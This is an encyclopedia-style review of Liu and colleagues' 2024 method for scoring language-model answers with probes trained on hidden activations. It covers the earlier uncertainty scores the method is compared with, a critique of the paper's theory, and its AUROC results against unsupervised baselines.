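# Supervised uncertainty estimation for language models from hidden activations (Liu et al. 2024)

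## Scoring the reliability of a language model's answers before April 2024

Supervised uncertainty estimation is a way to judge how far to trust a single answer from a language model. A developer collects many of the model's answers, marks each one right or wrong against a reference answer, and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the marks. For a new question without a reference answer, the small model returns a confidence score from 0 to 1, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. A system can then withhold a low-scoring answer or pass the question to a person. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, proposed a version in which the small model takes as input the numbers that the language model computes internally while it processes the question and the answer. Several other ways of scoring answers existed when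 they began this work, and most needed no marked answers.

### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. If $x$ is the question and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

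$$p(y \mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

A language model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its layers then update the vectors one layer at a time, mixing in information from the rest of the text, and a final step converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. The vectors at all these layers are called hidden activations, and the user doesn't see them. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token.

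A language model generates text token by token without checking facts. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives three reasons why fluent text can be false. First, the model cannot take back a token. A sentence about Pluto may plausibly begin "Pluto is the smallest", since Pluto was once considered the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false because Pluto is the second largest. Second, probability can be split among many correct phrasings, so a wrong phrasing can be more likely than any single correct one. Third, sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. In each case, the false text is as grammatical and assured as a true answer.

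### Ranking and calibration

To show which answers to distrust, the scores must rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, only the pair 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

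Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by score, then average the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. Scores can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving the five scores above leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but the scores then average 0.28 for a set of answers of which 60% are correct. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) also pointed out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence has no calibration error, even though its scores are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

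Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Temperature scaling, for example, fits one parameter on a set of graded answers and uses it to rescale all the scores. This doesn't change their order, so it can't improve how well they rank the answers.

### Scores that need no marked answers

The cheapest score is a by-product of generation. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can take the probability of the answer, or the average over its tokens, from the same run that produced it. A close relative is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position in the text:

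$$H(p) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary and $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, about 0.69 when two tokens share it equally, and higher as the probability spreads over more tokens. The answer's score is the average or maximum entropy over its tokens, and a high score is taken as a sign of low confidence.

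Both quantities depend heavily on wording. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7B assigned "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of a longer, true sentence saying that water is essential. Averaging over tokens reduces the effect of length but not the effect of phrasing. A model may split its probability between "Paris is France's capital" and "France's capital is Paris" even when it assigns almost no probability to any other city being the capital.

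Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, designed semantic entropy to remove that effect. Their procedure samples several answers to the same question, then uses a separate language-inference model to group them by meaning: two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. It adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups,

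$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x),$$

where $c$ runs over the meanings. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, ordinary entropy is 0.94. Merging the first two answers brings it down to 0.33. With a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the answers lie in a supplied passage. The TriviaQA questions that the model got wrong had drawn 3.89 distinct meanings on average from ten samples, against 1.89 for those it got right.

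The method requires ten generations per question, plus the runs of the inference model. The formula uses the probabilities of the sampled answers but no hidden activations. It gives one number per question, so "Paris" and "London" get the same score as answers to the same question. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) use "uncertainty" only for this kind of quantity and "confidence" for a judgment on one particular answer. Many papers use the words loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, call their output an "uncertainty score" although a higher value means a more trustworthy answer.

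Verbalized confidence needs less access to the model than either method: the user prompts the model to state how likely its answer is to be right. This works on a closed commercial model that returns only text, and it takes one run if the model gives its answer and probability together, or two if the user asks for the probability afterwards. Tian and colleagues tried it on chat models tuned with human feedback, which tends to damage the calibration of token probabilities. For GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, the stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.068, which fell to 0.054 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Using the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one as the probability gave an error of 0.140.

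That gain is mostly in calibration. On a measure that depends on ranking (the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered), switching from sampling to stated confidence raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score only from 0.869 to 0.879. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the calibration error of the stated probabilities was still 0.389. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced a related technique called P(True), which shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the score. It requires token probabilities and a second run of the model.

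### Stable and wrong

Token probability, semantic entropy and stated confidence are all obtained without checking the answer against the facts. Token probability measures how likely the text is under the model, semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and a stated confidence is itself text generated by the model. If a model has learned a common error and repeats it in all ten sampled answers, its semantic entropy is zero, which indicates the highest possible confidence.

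Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that mainstream uncertainty scores are in effect clustering algorithms. Clustering sorts data into groups by similarity. It can measure how tight the groups are, but tightness is not evidence that a group corresponds to anything real. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly. Methods that build a graph of similarities between answers do so implicitly, and P(True), on their account, tests whether an answer falls in a region of the model's internal space associated with high belief. All of these scores miss the "confident hallucination", a wrong answer that the model gives every time. The scores also disagree with one another. On the question set QASC, the tenth of the questions with the highest semantic entropy and the tenth with the lowest P(True) had an overlap of 0.08, where 1 means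 identical sets.

An AUROC of 0.83 suggests that agreement predicts correctness well enough. Chen and colleagues respond that such averages are dominated by easy cases, in which the model's wrong answers vary, and obscure the stable errors that do the most harm. The practical effect depends on what share of a model's errors is stable, which can't be determined from an AUROC. They also consider the Bayesian objection that a score should measure the model's belief, so high confidence in a false belief is accurate. They reply, rightly it seems, that users want to know whether the answer is correct, and that researchers who grade their scores by AUROC against correctness have already accepted that standard.

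The paper exempts three families of methods from its criticism of clustering. The first is token-level entropy, which it sets aside as weak on free-form answers. Token-level entropy can also be low for a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. The second is ensembles, which measure disagreement among several separately trained models, but most developers cannot afford to train and run several large language models. The third, which the paper recommends, is classifiers trained on answers marked for correctness. These marks are available only during training. For a new answer, the classifier has only the model's internal activations, so it cannot distinguish a false answer from a true one that produces the same activations.

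Only experiments can settle whether the numbers differ. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a hopeful example in which the sampled answers of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters agree on a wrong result to a maths question, while its hidden activations lie near a direction associated with uncertainty. One example from such a small model shows that the difference can exist, but is little evidence of how often it does.

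### Probes before 2024

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a language model's internal features. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) had already trained one to predict whether answers from the chatbot BlenderBot were correct. BlenderBot answered under 5% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and only 14% of the answers it phrased confidently were right. The researchers used the probe's output to decide how much doubt the chatbot's wording should express. They also found that the question alone was enough for good predictions, so a probe of this kind may be learning which questions are hard.

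Kadavath and colleagues' second score, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether the model will answer a question correctly before it produces an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and marked them. They then added an extra output to the model and retrained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers. A 52-billion-parameter model retrained on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen TriviaQA questions. It scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, and 0.606 on LAMBADA, a text-completion task. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor. Kuhn and colleagues cited these results as a reason to do without marked answers. They also cited the computation required for the extra training, which their own hardware could not handle.

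Azaria and Mitchell reduced the computation needed by leaving the language model unchanged. Their probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a network with three small layers. It takes the hidden activations from one layer of the language model at the last word of a statement and outputs the probability that the statement is true. They wrote and collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA2-7B, compared with about 50% for guessing. Prompting OPT-6.7B to judge whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples, gave 54%.

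However, most of those statements came from templates filled in from tables. On 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B, SAPLMA's accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, while its AUROC reached 0.76. The probe ranked true sentences above false ones fairly well, but its scores were too high. Using some of the labeled sentences to choose a higher cut-off between "true" and "false" raised the best accuracy to 71%.

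The nearest predecessor, *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2023), appeared in December 2023. Snyder and colleagues had models answer questions from TriviaQA and another factual dataset, and marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer. They then trained small classifiers to predict the mark, with separate ones for token probabilities, hidden activations, the outputs of the attention mechanism (the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) and a measure of each question word's influence. All four used features taken just before the first answer token. On questions about birthplaces, with the model Falcon-40B, the attention features gave an AUROC of 0.81, the hidden activations 0.76, and token probabilities slightly less.

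Liu and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to formulate uncertainty estimation for language models as a supervised task and to study how internal states encode uncertainty. Read broadly, this claim is wrong, because three groups had already trained predictors of a model's own correctness on answers marked as correct or incorrect. The semantic entropy paper, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, also discusses supervised predictors as the rival approach. Their literature review lists the work of Kadavath and colleagues among the unsupervised methods, which is accurate for P(True) but not for P(IK), a supervised method.

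P(IK) scores questions and requires retraining the whole model, SAPLMA was trained mostly on statements the model had not produced, and the classifiers of Snyder and colleagues ran before the model answered. Liu and colleagues instead defined the task as estimating the quality of a finished answer of any length, either as right or wrong or on a graded scale. Their probe uses both activations and probabilities. They compared it with semantic entropy and verbalized confidence, and extended it to closed models by running those models' answers through an open model.

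## The method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024

### The task

Liu and colleagues set out to learn a function $g$ such that

$$g(x,y)\approx \mathbb{E}\left[s(y,y_{\text{true}})\mid x,y\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the language model's answer, and $y_{\text{true}}$ is a reference answer. The scoring function $s$ compares the two answers and returns a number from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible reference answers, since a sentence can have several good translations. If $s$ returns only 0 or 1, the right-hand side is the probability that the answer is correct. The function $g$ doesn't take the reference answer, so it can score answers to new questions.

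For the many questions with only one correct answer, the expected value is exactly 0 or 1, and a perfect $g$ would mark every answer without error. A trained model can't do this because its only input is a list of features $v$ computed from the question and the answer. At best it learns the average score of answers with those features, so a score of 0.7 means that about 70% of such answers are correct. Liu and colleagues hoped to meet a stricter standard, with scores that are accurate for each individual answer.

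Because $y$ is an input, two answers to the same question can get different scores. On a TriviaQA question about the name for the science of sound in rooms and concert halls, Gemma-7B, a Google model with 7 billion parameters, answered "Acoustical", which counted as wrong. The version of the method that uses the model's hidden activations gave this answer 0.51 and the correct answer, "Acoustics", 0.73, whereas semantic entropy would give both the same value.

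Sensitivity to the exact answer also has a drawback. When asked which sitcom starred Leonard Rossiter as a supermarket manager, Gemma-7B gave the wrong answer, "Rising Damp" (the right answer is "Tripper's Day"), which got a score of 0.86. The same answer with a full stop at the end got 0.40.

### From marked answers to a score

The procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, uses two language models. The target model writes the answers, and the tool model reads each question and answer and supplies the features. The same model can play both roles. The developer leaves the parameters of both unchanged and trains only a small additional model, the probe.

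1. The target model answers the questions in a dataset that comes with reference answers. It can answer a question several times, and each different answer becomes a separate training example.
2. The scoring function compares each answer $y_i$ with its reference answer, which gives a value $z_i$. In the experiments this is a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The tool model processes each question together with its answer, and the developer records the features $v_i$.
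4. The probe $\hat g$ learns to predict $z_i$ from $v_i$.
5. For a new question, the target model writes an answer, the tool model processes the question and answer, and the probe turns the resulting features into a confidence score.

Scoring an answer therefore takes at most one extra run of a language model over a finished text, whereas semantic entropy needs about ten generated answers. Most of the work is collecting the marked answers, which the developer must do in advance.

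### The features

Twenty of the features come from token probabilities, ten for the answer and ten for the question. At each position in the text, the tool model supplies the entropy of its prediction and the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The method summarizes these values over the whole answer:

- the maximum, minimum, average and standard deviation of the entropy;
- the same four statistics for the negative logarithm of the token probability;
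- the average and standard deviation of the token probability itself.

It then does the same for the question, where the numbers describe how predictable the wording of the question is to the model.

The remaining features are hidden activations from the middle layer, which is layer 16 of 32 in LLaMA2-7B. The method takes them at the last token of the question and again at the last token of the answer. In models of this type, the vector for a token can draw only on that token and the text before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. For LLaMA2-7B, with 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, the total is

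$$2\times 4096+20=8212$$

features. Multiple-choice questions need fewer, since the answer is a single letter. The method converts the model's outputs for A, B, C and D into four probabilities that add up to 1, sorts them from highest to lowest, and adds their entropy. Together with the activations at the answer letter, this makes $5+4096=4101$ features. Sorting removes the information about which letter the model favored and keeps only how decisively it chose.

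With thousands of features and limited training data, a probe can easily pick up coincidences. Liu and colleagues therefore keep all the probability features but only 300 of the activations, which they select in three ways. A hundred come from the Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. If $a_i$ is the list of activations for answer $i$, the Lasso chooses an intercept $b$ and weights $w$ to minimize

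$$\sum_i (z_i-b-w\cdot a_i)^2+\lambda\sum_k |w_k|$$

The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The method keeps the 100 activations with the largest weights in absolute value. Because the Lasso fits the weights of all activations jointly, it tends not to select several activations that carry the same information.

Another hundred are the activations that have the highest mutual information with the correctness label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The last hundred are those with the strongest Pearson correlation with the label. Pearson correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss some informative activations. For example, if an activation takes extreme values in both directions when the answer is wrong and stays near zero when it is right, its correlation may be close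 to zero even though its mutual information is high.

The probe is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts answers into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether the average entropy exceeds some value. It then scores each answer by the share of training answers in its group that were correct. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the data, and the forest averages the trees' scores. With the selected activations, the forest has 150 trees that each apply at most eight tests to an answer, and each test is the best one found among 45 randomly chosen features.

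When the probe uses only the 20 probability features, the forest is smaller, with 100 trees that each apply at most four tests to an answer. If the larger forest, which uses activations, does better, the reason may be the activations, its greater capacity, or both.

### Three levels of access

The white-box version uses the target model as its own tool model and takes all the features. The grey-box version does the same but takes only the features based on probabilities. It suits a service that reveals probabilities but hides activations, although the entropy features need the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The black-box version takes activations and probabilities from a different, open model, so it needs only the text of the target's answers. The developer must still collect and grade answers from the target to train the probe.

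A different model, the tool model, can supply the features because any language model can process text that another one wrote. The tool model's token probabilities measure how likely it would have been to write the same answer. If it has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it will probably give the answer "Sydney" a low probability, whichever model wrote that answer.

Models also tend to get the same questions wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al. 2026) compared three models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A feature that predicts errors in one model will therefore often predict errors in another.

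Liu and colleagues thought it natural to assume that a model's own activations carry more information about its answers than another model's do. Ashuach and colleagues tested a version of this assumption with probes that used only activations from the question. On complete test sets, probes on another model's activations matched those on the target's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. They then tested only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these, the target's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This test puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any signal in them that correctly predicts the other model's success gives the wrong label for the target. The 5% may therefore overstate the benefit of using a model's own activations.

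A knowledgeable tool model should help most when it is given the answer, but those probes were not given it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this case by retraining whole language models as predictors. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did. This suggests that, for the black-box version, a strong tool model matters more than a match between tool and target.

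### Testing the design

To test their choice of activations, Liu and colleagues compared the middle layer with the last one, and the last token with an average over all tokens of the answer, on question answering and translation. The differences were small, but the middle layer was generally better. They suggest, following Azaria and Mitchell, that the last layer is more specialized in predicting the next token than in summarizing the text so far.

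Liu and colleagues also compared activations from the question, from the answer, and from both together. Using question features alone consistently did worse than also using answer features. Adding the question's activations to the answer's made little difference, so about half of the 8,212 features are close to redundant. This is presumably because the activations at the answer's last token already contain information about the question.

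Liu and colleagues' comparison shows that a generated answer adds information about a language model's uncertainty beyond what the question provides. It doesn't establish their conclusion that the model can't capture uncertainty without generating an answer. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) had already predicted correctness well on trivia questions from the question alone.

Using a larger tool model did not clearly help. For answers by Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B was about as useful as LLaMA2-7B, and for answers by LLaMA2-7B, Gemma-7B was about as useful as Gemma-2B. Liu and colleagues infer that larger models do not necessarily encode more about uncertainty, and they recommend using the target as its own tool when possible. However, the larger model in each test was only two to four times the size of the smaller one, and both came from the same family. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Qwen had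 an advantage over Llama although the models were nearly equal in size, so size may be a poor guide to how well a model can judge answers.

Finally, they calculated the correlation between each activation and the correctness label on TriviaQA. Some positions in the activation vector, which they call "uncertainty neurons", had a clearly positive or negative correlation. Gemma-7B had more of them than LLaMA2-7B. These correlations do not show that the neurons represent uncertainty. A neuron that responds to popular topics would also correlate with correctness, because models answer questions on popular topics more reliably. To find out what such a neuron does, one would have to change its value and observe the effect on the model, which this study did not do.

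### Why hidden activations should help

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using activations. Traditional methods for correcting a classifier's confidence, such as temperature scaling, use only its output score, not the features from which it computed the score. In a proposition, they explain why ignoring the features works for a classifier trained with the log loss (cross-entropy).

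Suppose a classifier sees features $X$ and must predict a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1, for example whether a picture shows a cat. For pictures with features $x$, let $\eta$ be the true probability that $Y=1$. A classifier that reports the probability $v$ has an expected log loss of

$$L(\eta,v)=-\eta\log v-(1-\eta)\log(1-v)$$

The derivative with respect to $v$ is $(v-\eta)/(v(1-v))$. It is negative below $\eta$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at $v=\eta$, when the classifier reports the true probability. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, use the standard term "proper" for losses with this property. The best possible classifier is therefore

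$$f^*(x)=\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid X=x)$$

and the proposition adds that $Y$ is independent of $X$ once $f^*(X)$ is known. Among all pictures with a score of 0.8, 80% show cats, and nothing else in the features could help to tell which ones. The result assumes a classifier flexible enough to represent $f^*$ and, in effect, unlimited training data. Liu and colleagues consider both assumptions roughly true of large modern models.

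A corollary to the proposition covers other losses. It states that if the prediction that minimizes a loss differs from the true probability, the independence fails for some distribution of the data. The features then contain information about $Y$ that the output has lost. Liu and colleagues apply this to language models by letting $Y$ be the correctness of an answer and $X$ the features of the question and answer. They write that language models are often trained with some other loss, such as the negative log-likelihood of the next token, and argue that a method should use the hidden activations because of this misalignment.

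The corollary, for which the paper gives no proof, is false as stated. A counterexample follows from the composite losses that Reid and Williamson study, which combine a proper loss with a function that re-expresses its predictions on another scale. Take the log loss, but let the classifier report the square of its probability:

$$\tilde l(y,v)=-y\log\sqrt v-(1-y)\log(1-\sqrt v)$$

The best report is now $v=\eta^2$. When the true probability is 0.8, the classifier reports 0.64, so the condition of the corollary holds. But the output has lost no information, because taking the square root recovers 0.8. The independence holds for every distribution.

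Information disappears only if different probabilities lead to the same output. A loss that counts only wrong yes-or-no decisions has this effect because the best decision is "yes" for probabilities of both 0.6 and 0.9. But the independence fails only if the data contain cases with different probabilities and the same best decision. A corrected corollary would show only that some distribution breaks the independence, and would give no reason to think that questions and answers from a language model follow such a distribution.

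A more basic problem with the application to language models is that they are trained to predict text, not to judge whether it is factually correct. The negative log-likelihood of the next token is a log loss with one class for each token in the vocabulary instead of two. With enough data and capacity, minimizing it leads the model to assign each possible next token its true probability. Suppose 60% of the documents that complete a certain sentence repeat a popular error. A perfect next-token predictor would give the error a probability of 0.6, which correctly predicts the text but is a poor measure of whether the claim is true.

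The two targets can coincide. In a collection of exam questions followed by correct answer letters, the probability of the next token is also the probability that the letter is correct. The link is looser for free-form answers, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that it often holds. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

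Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the good calibration to the training loss. If a model put 70% of its probability on one meaning but was right in only 60% of such cases, it could lower its loss by making all phrasings of that meaning less likely. Training should find such an easy improvement, as long as the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind exists, and they support the rest of the argument with partial proofs and experiments.

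Next-token training can thus produce useful confidence about correctness, contrary to a strong reading of the misalignment argument. Hidden activations can still be useful, because a well-calibrated score may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that always reports its average accuracy is well calibrated, but its score is the same for every answer. The explanation also offers some support for probes, because if a model must represent its likely answers before it writes, a probe might get from the activations in one run the estimate that sampling needs many runs to produce.

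The theory doesn't single out hidden activations, however. The model computes them from the question and the answer, so they can't contain any information about correctness that the text and the model's parameters don't determine. If the model's output has lost information, a separate classifier that takes the text as input might recover it too. It takes experiments to find out whether activations are the most convenient source.

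### Can an unsupervised score do better?

Liu and colleagues expect supervised estimation to perform better than unsupervised scores, partly because it learns from marked answers. A proof in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives this some support. It shows that no score calculated from a given set of features has a better ROC curve than the true probability of the label given those features. The AUROC is the area under this curve. *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of that probability is equally good, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

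This bound applies to scores that use the same features. The average entropy of an answer is one of the 20 probability features, so ranking answers by average entropy cannot beat the ideal supervised score. Semantic entropy depends on other sampled answers, and verbalized confidence depends on a further reply from the model. Neither is among the features, so either could in principle do better.

The bound also applies to the true probability, which a forest trained on a limited number of answers only approximates. The approximation can be especially poor when new questions differ from those in the training data. The grey-box version trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.706 on Gemma-7B's answers to CoQA, while one of its own inputs, the best single score based on token probabilities or entropy, reached 0.720 without any training.

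## The 2024 results against unsupervised scores and stated confidence

### Datasets and marking rules

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the open models Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The tasks were the question sets TriviaQA and CoQA, translation from French into English (WMT-14) and the multiple-choice test MMLU. Each prompt included solved examples, five for MMLU and three for the other tasks, to show the model the expected format.

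An MMLU answer is correct if its letter matches the key. For the other tasks, a program marks answers by word overlap. The measure for TriviaQA and CoQA is ROUGE-1. If $P$ is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, the usual formula is

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer counts as correct if its word overlap with the reference scores at least 0.3. For example, "Bo Donaldson" shares both its words with the reference "Bo Donaldson & The Heywoods", which has four words, not counting the ampersand. Precision is therefore 1 and recall is 0.5, and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.67. Translations must score above 0.3 on BLEU, which also compares sequences of several words.

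These rules can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. "Acoustical" gets 0 against the reference "Acoustics" because the two words aren't identical. "The capital of France is Paris" would get 0.29 against "Paris" and count as wrong. By the same formula, the wrong answer "Oakwood Colliery" would get 0.5 against "Neptune Colliery" and count as correct, although Liu and colleagues list its score as 0.

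*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that such mistakes can distort comparisons between confidence scores. It tested ROUGE-L, a close relative of ROUGE-1, with the same cut-off of 0.3. On 200 answers chosen to include many disputed cases, ROUGE-L's agreement with human annotators was 0.142, against 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. For a Mistral model's answers to real search queries, replacing the ROUGE labels with the judge's cut the AUROC of one score based on token probabilities from 0.852 to 0.584. For LLaMA3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the same change raised that score's AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789. Including solved examples in the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, eliminated the average difference in AUROC for LLaMA3.1 but not for Mistral.

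Better correctness labels don't always change an uncertainty score's measured performance much. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), word overlap marked 25.9% of 790 answers as correct and a language-model judge marked 54.6%, but the AUROC of the uncertainty score under study rose only from 0.571 to 0.599.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that purely random labeling errors affect all scores equally if the test set is large enough, but systematic errors can change which score comes out best. Systematic errors are a particular concern for a supervised method because its probe is trained and tested on the same kind of label. If ROUGE-1 tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, the probe can learn to give long answers low scores, which improves its test results. Unsupervised scores can't learn this bias because they aren't trained on the labels.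 Liu and colleagues did not have people or a language model re-mark the answers, so it is unclear how much of their gain on the three free-text tasks comes from this effect, which does not arise on MMLU.

### White-box results

Four of the baselines scored an answer by the maximum or average of its tokens' entropy or negative log probability. The other two were semantic entropy and verbalized confidence. On MMLU, the probability of the chosen letter and the entropy over the four letters replaced the token scores, and semantic entropy did not apply. For each case, the table compares the AUROC of the best baseline with that of the white-box version, which uses the target model's activations and probabilities.

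| Task | Model | Best unsupervised score | White-box version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Gemma-7B | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.020 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.773 | 0.897 | 0.124 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.021 |
| CoQA | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.037 |
| CoQA | LLaMA2-7B | 0.603 | 0.807 | 0.204 |
| CoQA | LLaMA3-8B | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.053 |
| WMT-14 | Gemma-7B | 0.811 | 0.855 | 0.044 |
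| WMT-14 | LLaMA2-7B | 0.712 | 0.779 | 0.067 |
| WMT-14 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.016 |
| MMLU | Gemma-7B | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | LLaMA2-7B | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.021 |
| MMLU | LLaMA3-8B | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.039 |

The white-box version beats the best baseline in all twelve cases, by a median of about 0.04. Picking the best baseline for each case favors the baselines, because a user wouldn't know in advance which one to use. For example, average entropy was the best baseline for Gemma's translations but tied for last among the four token scores on Gemma's CoQA answers.

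The two largest gains come from LLaMA2's answers to questions, where the baselines are unusually weak. A score based on the answer's least likely token reached only 0.565 for LLaMA2 on TriviaQA, against 0.857 for Gemma and 0.838 for LLaMA3. LLaMA2's answers, or the way they were processed, may have distorted the baseline scores.

The first version of the paper, from April 2024, adds to this doubt. In that version, Gemma had the large TriviaQA gain, from 0.797 to 0.963, while LLaMA2 rose from 0.835 to 0.879. LLaMA2's gain on CoQA was 0.052, about a quarter of what the October version reports. The October version does not explain the changes. Its MMLU transfer tests repeat the earlier numbers for Gemma, so the revision seems to have affected only some of the data. The white-box method wins in both versions of the paper, but the size of its lead and the model that benefits most differ between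 them.

Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but their question-answering tests used 2,000 answers. If 60% of these were correct, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly ±0.015 around an AUROC of 0.87. The TriviaQA gains of 0.02 for Gemma and LLaMA3 are therefore hard to distinguish from chance individually, though twelve wins out of twelve are unlikely to be luck.

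Semantic entropy did worse than average token entropy in all nine free-text cases. On translations it was close to guessing, at 0.51 to 0.57. This is not surprising, since BLEU is based on a translation's wording and semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording.

Later experiments found similar gains on newer models. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, 2025) trained linear probes on activations from four instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a probe on the activations at the answer token raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, whose token probability predicted correctness poorly. The gain was at most 0.03 for the other three models, which had baselines between 0.743 and 0.809. On TriviaQA, the probes reached 0.871 to 0.896, compared with 0.791 to 0.835 for semantic entropy, and also beat P(True).

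Unsupervised scores have improved too. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) samples eight extra answers, groups them by meaning and turns the groups into a multiple-choice question for the same model. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Without any correctness labels, this score reached 0.924 to 0.940 on TriviaQA for seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models differ from those of 2024, so this doesn't show that the score would have beaten the white-box version. However, the gains in the table are only over the baselines that Liu and colleagues chose. The new score also takes far more compute per answer than a probe does.

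### How much the activations add

The grey-box version uses only the target model's probabilities, so its results help separate the benefit of training from the benefit of activations. It beat the best unsupervised score in ten of twelve cases, tied in one and lost in one, but six of those wins were by less than 0.02. The white-box version beat the grey-box version in every case, by a median of about 0.03. Most of the improvement so seems to come from adding the activations, although the white-box version also uses a larger forest.

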